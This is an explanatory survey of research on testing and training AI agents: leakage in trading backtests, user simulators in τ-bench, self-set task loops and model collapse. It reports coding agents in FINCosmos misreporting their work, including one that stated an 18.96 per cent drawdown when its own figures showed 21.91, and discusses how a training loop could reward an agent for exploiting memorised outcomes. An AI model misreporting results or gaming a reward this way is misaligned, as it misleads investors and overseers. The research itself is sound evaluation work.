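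Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, checks for leaks by replacing every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and replaying the agent's recorded decisions. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked into the test. The first version of this check missed 12 of the 48 leaks Wang planted. It examined fixed days, but the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and in 2026 none of the fixed days fell on a decision day. Once Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48.

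### Models that remember the test period

A backtest with accurate publication times still leaks the future if the language model learned about the test period during training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, company names and 20-day periods from 2022, with no market data, and asked how each share had moved. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship), and it got the direction right 75 per cent of the time. For periods after its training cutoff, when its training data end, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95 per cent interval (−0.05 to 0.55) included zero.

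Other models recalled less. On the 2022 moves, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

One precaution is to hide the names. Wang ran each period both with real names and in a "blind" version that gave companies aliases, replaced dates with day numbers and rescaled prices. Across 43 matched pairs, agents that saw the real names held more shares and earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they were no better at choosing which shares to buy. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall much of 2022 but did not trade on it.

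That is mildly reassuring about tests but less so about training, because Wang's agents got no reward for using what they remembered. Suppose a training loop scored an agent by its profit in 2022. Any attempt in which the agent happened to avoid a share because it recalled the later crash would score well, and the update would make the agent more likely to use its recall that way again. The agent could end up doing very well in 2022 without having learned anything about trading. Wang also cites *Profit Mirage*, a study of trading agents whose backtested returns disappeared once the test moved beyond the period the model knew about.

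### What trading agents earned without the leaks

With these precautions, Wang tested six models from four companies on three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The agents could buy shares or hold cash, and they made 91 complete runs.

The main question was whether the models had any "alpha", the return left after subtracting what an agent's exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. An agent that keeps half its money in shares gets about half the market's gains and losses without any skill. In the median run, exposure to the market and these styles accounted for 78 per cent of the return, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. In 2022 all six models lost less than the market on average, but only because they held more cash. Their trades also did about as well as trades in random companies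 from the same industry on the same day.

A single run is weak evidence. With about a year of daily returns, the standard error of alpha was about 7 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 per cent to be distinguishable from chance. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, so any average skill was probably very small.

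Gencay reached a similar verdict, since none of the strategies an AI agent discovered passed the test. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched as widely as GPT-4.1, and its best strategy lost 29 per cent in the later period. But a strategy could make money and still fail. To pass, it needed a Sharpe ratio in the later period whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero, which over four years takes a ratio of about 1. In five repeat runs of the search on US shares, the chosen strategies all made money later, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Holding all the shares would also have failed, with a ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

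The nine-year test on exchange-traded funds was fairer. Holding the funds passed, and so did holding the S&P 500, but the agent's strategy lost 21 per cent. Even there, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would usually fall short, because it needs about 11 years to stand two standard errors above zero. (A portfolio with random weights made 23 per cent over the nine years, so a profit on unseen data proves little by itself.)

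Both studies are single-author preprints. Their results agree despite quite different methods, but both tested general-purpose models using public information about heavily traded markets, where an advantage is hardest to find. Neither rules out that an agent with better data, or one built around a tested signal, could do well.

### Agents that build their own backtests

In Wang's and Gencay's studies, careful people wrote the backtest. An investor may instead ask an AI agent to do the whole job. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated investor who has a particular strategy in mind and reveals the details only when asked. The agent has to work out the strategy, collect data from the web, write a backtest that uses no information from after a given date, and deliver the results. Programs then check the files and recalculate the returns.

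Four coding agents each attempted ten tasks three times, for 120 sessions in all. In 25 sessions the agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted. In 15 of those 25 it also kept its data within the cutoff, and in 14 of the 15 every trade came after the signal that triggered it. In all 14, the checking program could not reproduce the reported returns from the delivered trades.

The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but all of them failed at least one check. In one, the agent delivered a strategy that bought shares that had recently risen, although the investor wanted the reverse. The agent reported a largest fall in value of 18.96 per cent, just within the investor's limit of 20 per cent, but its own figures showed 21.91 per cent.

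The pass rate of zero somewhat understates how well the agents did. About 70 per cent of their turns hit a five-minute time limit, and nearly every session failed two strict checks on completeness. Without those checks, two sessions would have passed. Even then, the investor's satisfaction would have been a poor guide to whether a backtest was sound.

Cao and colleagues also let one agent keep notes between sessions and practise each task until it passed. It passed all ten, after a median of 34.5 attempts and a maximum of 132. Some of this was real learning, since on a typical task it failed 6.3 critical checks per session in the first five attempts and 2.6 in the last five before it passed. But stopping at the first success also rewards luck. An agent with a constant 3 per cent chance of passing each attempt would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in 35 attempts.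 On three tasks, the agent failed at least as many checks just before it passed as it had at the start.

The feedback can also leak what the investor wants. The agent received scores for how well its strategy matched the hidden one, and over many attempts it can learn from these scores without having to ask the investor. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that published rankings use agents that no longer learn from the feedback.

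### Forecasting questions that already have answers

Developers who test how well a language model predicts world events face the same difficulty. Waiting for events takes months, so they may instead ask about past ones, such as whether a central bank raised interest rates last March, and tell the model to answer as if it were February.

A model that has memorised only some of the outcomes can appear skilled at forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. If it has memorised the outcome of one question in five and answers those with certainty, its score improves to 0.20. A model that has memorised no outcomes would score about the same if it made every forecast with 72 per cent confidence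 and was right 72 per cent of the time.

Using only questions from after the training cutoff removes most of this leakage, but Cao and colleagues cite evidence that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its developer gives. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff doesn't prove that the earlier scores came from memory, because the later questions may be harder. Wang's memory test included a more direct comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Luna forecast share moves over the next 20 days from the same market data with and without the company's name. The names did not improve its forecasts, even though the model could recall so much of 2022.

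If the model can search the web, the search results may contain the answer. A filter for pages from before March can let through an old page that someone has since updated, or one whose sidebar links to a newer headline. The choice of questions can give the outcome away too. Someone writing questions from April's news is more likely to include "Will the chief executive resign by the end of March?" if the resignation happened.

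Repeated attempts inflate scores here, as they do in finance. If a developer tries 30 prompts on the same 200 settled questions and reports only the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The 200 questions may also amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. If half of them depend on the outcome of one election, a model that guessed the outcome confidently and correctly gets credit for that one guess 100 times.

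### One live test or many replays

A live test avoids look-ahead leaks completely, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the model trades. Wang lists several live arenas in which language models trade current markets, including LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader, Agent Market Arena and DeepFund. But a live test can't be repeated over the same days. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days, and a model released the following year can't trade those days live.

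Fifty trading days is also a very short test. Over that time, luck gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a worthless strategy can easily beat an excellent one. The models' own choices vary randomly too. In Wang's backtests, rerunning a model with a different random seed changed its return by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Running several copies of each model at once would average out this variation, but not the luck of the market, because every copy would trade over the same 50 days.

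Backtests can cover a boom, a slump and a crash, and anyone can repeat them when a new model appears. Wang's replays produced 9,101 purchases and sales to analyse. But researchers have to choose between short tests and ones compromised by the models' training data. The StockBench benchmark uses only the months after its models' training cutoffs, which gives a small sample from one kind of market. Another benchmark, FinSABER, covers two decades, but the models were trained on text about most of those years.

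Training requires trying the same situation many times and comparing the results. A live market doesn't allow this, so the system has to practice on a replay of past data. Developers can still test it live at the end, once they have frozen it. Bailey and colleagues praise an early example by Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, using data that did not exist yet.

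Live testing protects against repeated attempts only if developers report every system they test. If they put ten worthless versions through six-month live tests and publish only the best result, that result has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.2.

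## Simulating the people a system works with

A backtest can reuse old share prices because a small trade barely moves them. But a customer's next message depends on what the refund agent just wrote, so practice conversations need something that can reply. This is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the person the agent serves.

### How a user simulator works

τ-bench, which contains the mock shop where Mei Davis returns her water bottle, also has a mock airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 115 tasks in the shop and 50 at the airline, and in the original version GPT-4 plays every customer. Yao and colleagues give it the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, but not the agent's exchanges with the database. It writes one message at a time and ends the conversation with a special stop marker. In the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated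 customer can use tools too, as in real technical support, where both sides have to do something, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

A simulator can judge the result as well as write the user's messages. τ-bench uses a program that checks the database to judge the result, but many other set-ups use a language model to rate the agent as if the model had been the customer.

Most developers use an ordinary chatbot model for both jobs. This is cheap, but *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, while real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. The alternative is to train a model on the human side of recorded conversations, so that it learns to predict what the person wrote next.

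### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers in τ-bench. Working at Carnegie Mellon University, they recruited 451 participants online and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

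By τ-bench's own scoring, the agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8 per cent. (The highest of 31 results is probably a little lucky, but luck wouldn't put most of them above the human figure.)

The simulated customers were easier to serve. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

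| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the first two in a full sentence and said it didn't remember the third. It finished in three turns. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was, and needed eight turns.

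The difference was larger when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice without explaining. GPT-4o apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to a booking other than the one in its instructions. An agent trained with simulated customers like this gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

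Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons in an index from 0 to 100. If a habit has a rate of M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness measured 49.0, compared with 15.3 for people, which gives it a score of about 48. The index averages six parts. Four cover the simulated customer's behaviour: style, how it shares information, clarification and reactions to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers, and their ratings of its work, match the results with real people. Comparing separate groups of people with one another gave an index of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0.

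More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.5, well above Claude Opus 4 at 59.2. A simulator can produce roughly the right success rates without behaving much like a person. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from its success rate with people by 8.6 points on average, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. But Gemini scored only 61.9 on the index.

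Four of the 31 simulators were specialised models, trained to imitate users or to sound human. The agent did worse with all four than it did with people. These simulators also scored low on the index, so the agent's worse results don't seem to be due to realistic difficulty. Zhou and colleagues blame the simulators' poor ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

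### Who decides that a conversation went well

After each conversation, the participants filled in a questionnaire about the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher than the participants did. Its ratings of how human-like the agent felt were higher by 55 per cent of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower. Training an agent with these ratings as the reward could reinforce a manner that customers find robotic.

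τ-bench's program has a different problem. When it gave a reward of 0, people still judged the conversation successful 70.6 per cent of the time. When it gave a reward of 1, they called 33 per cent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same in both groups.

The program wasn't necessarily wrong in that 70.6 per cent of its failures, because the participants judged as customers, who may be satisfied with a refund that the rules forbid or unhappy with a correct refusal. Of the conversations that people marked as unsuccessful because of a clearly explained policy, 81 per cent had a reward of 1. The program measures only whether the agent left the database in the prescribed state, which is one part of good service, so a refund agent trained on this reward alone isn't rewarded for improving the other parts.

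### Asking the simulator to be less helpful

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate customers more realistically by describing real customers in the prompt, but the simulation got worse overall. On 50 tasks, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on these tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and expressions of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

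This was one prompt tested on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might work. But any instruction can affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change, and a developer with no human conversations to compare with would not notice.

The study's human data also has weaknesses. The participants were role-playing, with no money or travel plans at stake, and they came mostly from one English-speaking population in the United States. The study kept only the conversations that passed GPT-5's screening for effort and faithful role-play, which may have removed some of the confusion and carelessness that real customers show. The researchers repeated part of the simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found a similar ranking of simulators, but the human participants talked only to GPT-5.2. Later audits also found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench. These faults affect the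 absolute success rates more than the comparison between people and simulators, because both faced the same tasks.

### Which customers the simulator resembles

Two months earlier, in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had reported a smaller comparison with a wider range of people. They ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

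The agent's average success rate was 50 per cent with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 per cent with Americans. The gap was small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of Americans on tasks it never solved in simulation, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks it solved there three times out of five.

The first result may be partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30 per cent, it still has a 17 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. The agent will therefore tend to do better when retested on tasks selected for five failures, even with the same simulator. Selection is a poor explanation for the second result. The agent solved about 68 per cent of all the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so its success rate on tasks selected at 60 per cent should have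 risen slightly by chance alone. Still, each group had only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

The agent's success also varied with the customer's dialect. It succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

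Simulated customers also predicted success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A shop that tested its refund agent only in simulation would not see which customers it was serving worst. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Changing the prompt made the simulator more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use polite phrases sparingly, its predictions improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city improved its match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened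 its match with Kenyans by 8.6 points.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers are much more polite than people and that an agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. In the second study, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate on the shop tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. A developer could mistake a change of that size for an improvement in the agent.

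The two studies differ on whether simulation only makes tasks easier. In the Carnegie Mellon study, most simulators raised the success rate, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated and human customers wrote messages of similar average length, whereas GPT-4o in the Carnegie Mellon study almost never wrote the very short replies that people did. The studies used different agents, and the smaller Seshadri study removed personality from the instructions and gave participants an opening line with their email address. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and no experiment has separated their effects. The Carnegie Mellon study is better evidence about τ-bench as a whole because it used all the tasks and 31 simulators, though the Seshadri study is better evidence about differences between users.

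Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who had caused the failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was to blame in 48.9 per cent of cases and the customer in 40.0 per cent. With people, the agent was to blame in 24.5 per cent and the customer in 62.2 per cent. An agent trained on the simulated failures would mostly learn to carry out clear requests more accurately, when many of the human failures came from misunderstanding. (Some of the human errors probably came from the role-play, because a participant can forget a line of the script, while a real customer has no script to forget.)

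### Partners who are not copies

The same problem appeared in games before anyone used language models to simulate customers. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so the copies simulate its future partners. This can work very well in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against people too. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because a good move depends on what the partner will do.

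In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well agents trained by self-play work with people. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The agents scored highly when paired with copies of themselves and much worse when paired with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, both cooks have to go round in the same direction. Two copies can settle on clockwise and never learn what to do when someone comes the other way. The researchers also recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and used that model as the training partner for a new agent. This agent generally did better with people, even though the imitation was crude.

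Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, gave a similar result. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent without any human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. Meta's later system Cicero (2022) used records of human play and conversation, and finished in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game in an online league. Human data gave these systems information about their partners that they could not get from playing against copies of themselves.

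### Training with simulated users and testing with people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent experiment for chatbots. They trained separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same, including the two language models that scored each conversation.

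The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after training on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns each. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

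| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator (0–100) | Score with simulator trained on human data (0–100) | How often people preferred it to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Trained with simulator trained on human data | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in that simulator by 20 points but had no detectable effect on people's choices. The 95 per cent interval runs from 46.5 to 54.9, so a small benefit is possible. The training scores alone would have shown almost no difference between the two trained assistants. With the other simulator, the difference was nearly 10 points. For an assistant whose role-played practice conversations began with real users' opening messages, it was about 4 points and grew as the conversations got longer.

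Making the role-playing more realistic helped a little, but training the simulator on human data helped more. The researchers tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, with other language models judging the answers. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the original 55.4 per cent of the time. Starting each practice conversation with a real user's first message raised this to 59.9 per cent, and adding personalities such as "Be Impatient" raised it to 61.3. With the simulator trained on human data, the figure was 68.4 per cent. Using a larger model for role-playing did not improve the results significantly, but using a larger model trained on human data raised the figure to 75.0.

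On WildBench, the advantage of the human data was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points over simple role-playing, and was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. This is consistent with the idea that the simulator's realism matters most where the user decides what counts as a good answer, since a mathematics problem has the same solution whoever asks.

The human test covered only writing tasks and small assistants, and it included only the simplest role-playing simulator. The 58 per cent preference is also modest, since people chose the original assistant about four times in ten. But because only the simulator changed, this is the most direct evidence available on whether a simulated user's realism affects the people who use the trained system.

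### A prompted simulator that helped

An earlier experiment had a better result with a role-playing simulator. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted to train a model to ask questions and make suggestions instead of answering a vague request at once. Rewarding each reply on its own would discourage this, because a question completes nothing. They therefore scored a reply by simulating what might follow:

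1. The model proposes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a hidden goal, continues the conversation with the model for a few turns.
3. The program scores the whole conversation, and the average over several possible continuations becomes the reward for the reply.

The score of a conversation is

task result − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. On document tasks, the task result measured how closely the finished text matched a real article that the simulated user had in mind.

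In simulation, one version of the trained 8-billion-parameter model raised its interactivity rating on document tasks from 46 to 92 out of 100. In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with its help, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. The two gains can't be compared directly because the measures differ, but practice with a prompted language model produced a real benefit. Li and colleagues also report that tests with people confirmed the gains of UserRL, a 2025 system that trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion.

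Role-playing may have worked here and not for Suh and colleagues because part of the reward came from a real article, so the model couldn't earn full marks merely by pleasing a cooperative user. The lesson was also simple. To learn that asking a question can save time later, a model needs a user who hasn't revealed everything, and a hidden goal provides that even if the user's manner is unrealistic. Learning to handle an annoyed customer who answers in two words probably requires a more realistic simulated user. This explanation is still a guess, because the experiments also differed in their starting models and training methods.

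### Simulators built for the job

Newer specialised simulators are designed to learn more than people's wording. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a 9-billion-parameter model, in three stages. It first learned to predict users' messages in recorded conversations. It then learned from conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, including changing its requirements and refusing to clarify, at suitable moments.

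They report that GPT-5.5 succeeds in 63.6 per cent of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading general-purpose models play the customer. The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, and is probably the same measurement. If so, some of the difference comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2, and the accuracy of MIMESIS on this test is uncertain too.

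Their training experiment doesn't depend on that figure. Agents that trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. They also did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users, all of them language models. This result is encouraging because, in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators was also the one that people preferred. A test with people is still needed, because the nine language models may behave unrealistically in the same ways.

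A simulator trained on human data can also become outdated as the agent changes. The people in WildChat's first release wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues' assistant still scored 82.8 when they checked it against a second simulator, trained on conversations from a different period with different chatbots. But a shop would have to train its simulator on messages that customers wrote to human clerks, and people may write quite differently to a machine that can refund them in seconds. The shop could learn how their messages differ only from conversations with the new agent.

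## Loops that set their own tasks and grade their own work

In most experiments with simulated users, people still wrote the tasks or supplied real conversations. Some developers want to remove that dependence by having one language model invent the tasks, attempt them and grade the attempts. Such a loop can run for as long as someone pays for computing time. Whether the model learns anything useful depends mainly on how accurate the grades are.

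### One model in several roles

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on tasks that it had written itself. Two of their four test environments were τ-bench's shop and airline. In the shop, the loop works like this:

1. As the "challenger", the model calls the shop's tools to find out which customers, orders and products exist.
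2. It writes a task with four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the outcome, an example solution and three failure cases.
3. A code interpreter runs the checking program on the solution and the failure cases. The loop keeps the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails.
4. As the "executor", the model attempts the remaining tasks while another copy of it plays the customer. The checking program gives each attempt a reward of 0 or 1.
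5. The update trains the model on its successful attempts.

The interpreter in step 3 catches many bad tasks, such as returning an item from an order that doesn't exist. But it can't check whether a task resembles what real customers ask for, or whether the checking program agrees with the shop's written rules. If the model writes a task that wrongly gives customers 60 days to return an item, and the database accepts late returns, the task passes the filter.

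*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses the interpreter more heavily, because its tasks are puzzles about short programs. The model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output, which is then used to grade the model's answers.

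The model also earns a reward for proposing tasks of the right difficulty. If s is the average success rate on a task, the reward for proposing it is 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. A task the model solves once in eight tries earns 0.875, while an impossible one earns nothing. Self-set tasks are often too easy to teach anything or too hard to understand, according to *AERO* (2026), and a rule like this discourages both.

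| Part of the loop | Self-Challenging | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the tasks | The model | The model |
| Checks that a task is valid | An interpreter, using the model's own test cases | An interpreter |
| Responds to actions | Existing tools and database, with the model as customer | An interpreter |
| Grades attempts | A program the model wrote | An interpreter |

So neither loop is fully closed. Zhou and colleagues also needed working copies of the shop and the airline, which other people had built.

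With 800 self-written tasks and 12,000 attempts, their model's average success rate on the benchmarks' own tasks rose from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2 to 44.9 per cent. Success rose only from 8.9 to 13.0 per cent in the shop and from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent at the airline. An earlier method, PAE, also has a model propose tasks but lacks this code check, and averaged 12.9 per cent. The check probably explains part of the difference, though the methods differ in other ways.

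The small model reached 28.9 per cent in the shop environment when it learned from attempts that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, made on self-written tasks. A shortage of good attempts to learn from seems to have limited the small model there more than a shortage of tasks.

### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

A common objection is that a model can't learn anything new from its own output because no information enters the loop. Information theory has a precise version of this argument. Let W be some fact about the world, θ the model before training and θ′ the model afterwards. If the training material depends on W only through what the model already contains, the data-processing inequality gives

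I(W; θ′) ≤ I(W; θ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the shop wants to know how many customers with a wobbly chair would accept a repair kit instead of a refund. If the model has no evidence about this, counting the answers of a million invented customers will only reflect its initial guess, so someone has to ask real customers.

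However, mutual information ignores the work of calculating. The prime factors of 8,633 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so in this sense they carry no new information, yet a model that knows the rules may be unable to name them. Someone who tries each prime in turn finds the answer on the 24th division. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A loop could have a model guess the factors of thousands of numbers, multiply to check, and train on the correct guesses. The model could become much better at factoring without receiving a single fact from outside. (Self-play in board games works for the same reason, since the rules already determine who wins.)

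This is also how Absolute Zero can improve a model. Its 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about 15 points on average on mathematics benchmarks and 5 on coding ones, although the loop used no problems written by people. The gains of Zhou and colleagues may come largely from their model becoming more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Before training, it solved 27.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in four tries, which is more than the 23.5 per cent it solved on a single try after training.

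Self-grading works if the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. Suppose 30 per cent of its attempts are right, and it accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The accepted attempts are then

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66 per cent

right, so training on them should help. If the model accepted 90 per cent of the wrong ones too, the figure would still be 30 per cent and the grades would teach it nothing about correctness. Factoring is at the favourable end because multiplication settles the matter. Refund conversations are much less favourable, since a model that doesn't know what annoys Mei Davis will probably make the same mistake when it writes the reply and when it grades it.

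Such mistakes are more likely to coincide when the roles share one set of weights. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a single model that learns to write tasks, solve them and judge the solutions, and argues that progress in one role helps the others. An error in one role could spread to the others in the same way. A model that wrongly treats gift cards as refundable could write tasks about refunding them, refund them and grade the refunds as correct.

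Some loops without an answer key use a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and the loop rewards the attempts that match the most common answer. This helps when the right answer is usually the most common one. But according to *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), rewarding agreement also makes the model's solutions less varied, which in turn worsens the reward signal. Once every attempt gives the same answer, the vote can no longer correct a mistake.

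### Model collapse

Losing variety is also the main symptom of model collapse, which can happen when models train on ungraded text from earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive nonsense.

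A single normal distribution illustrates the mechanism. If you draw 100 numbers from it, estimate its mean and variance from them by maximum likelihood, draw the next 100 from the estimated distribution, and repeat, each round multiplies the variance by 99/100 on average. The expected variance falls to 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds and to less than 1 per cent after 500.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They proved that in a simple regression model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if synthetic data replace the earlier data. If the synthetic data are added to all the earlier data, including the original real data, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value.

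Even when the error doesn't run away, synthetic data can limit what a model learns. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a similar kind of regression that even a small fixed share of it can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues found a more useful remedy, selecting the synthetic data with a verifier. Even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse in their experiments on a matrix calculation and news summaries. Collapse is therefore a smaller worry for a loop with a good code check than for one that trains on whatever the model writes.

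### Seven games with the score hidden

*S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models improve with practice when they have to judge their own play. It used seven text games, including Minesweeper, Tetris, Snake and a chess-like puzzle about how pieces move. At every step, the model chose an action and estimated the reward it would earn. The game program calculated the true reward, but only the researchers saw it.

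The models practised on easier versions of most games. In Minesweeper, for example, they had two extra lives during practice, but in the test the first mine ended the game. Each model played 30 practice games and took a test of three new games at the start and after every third practice game. Seven models from OpenAI and Google carried their experience forward in two ways. In one condition they reread the record of earlier games with their scores, and in the other they read a summary of tips they had written from that record.

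Neither summaries nor full records were clearly better. Across the 49 combinations of model and game, summaries did better in 25 and full records in 21, with 3 ties. On the chess puzzle, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.53 with summaries and 0.02 with full records, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.21 with summaries and 0.55 with full records.

Summaries seem to work when the lesson fits into a short rule. In Tetris, o3-mini wrote that it should look at the next block before placing the current one, and it later cleared four lines in one game. But in Plants vs. Zombies, a game about defending a lawn, GPT-5.5 wrote that it should collect sunlight early and protect threatened lanes. The advice was sensible but didn't specify which lane to protect at a given moment, and the model's score fell from 38.7 to 32.3.

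The count of 25 to 21 is hard to interpret. The measure behind it adds up how far a model rises above its first test score and ignores any time spent below it. Each test is only three games, so luck affects the scores a lot. A model that learned nothing would still get credit whenever it got lucky, and would get more if its first test went badly.

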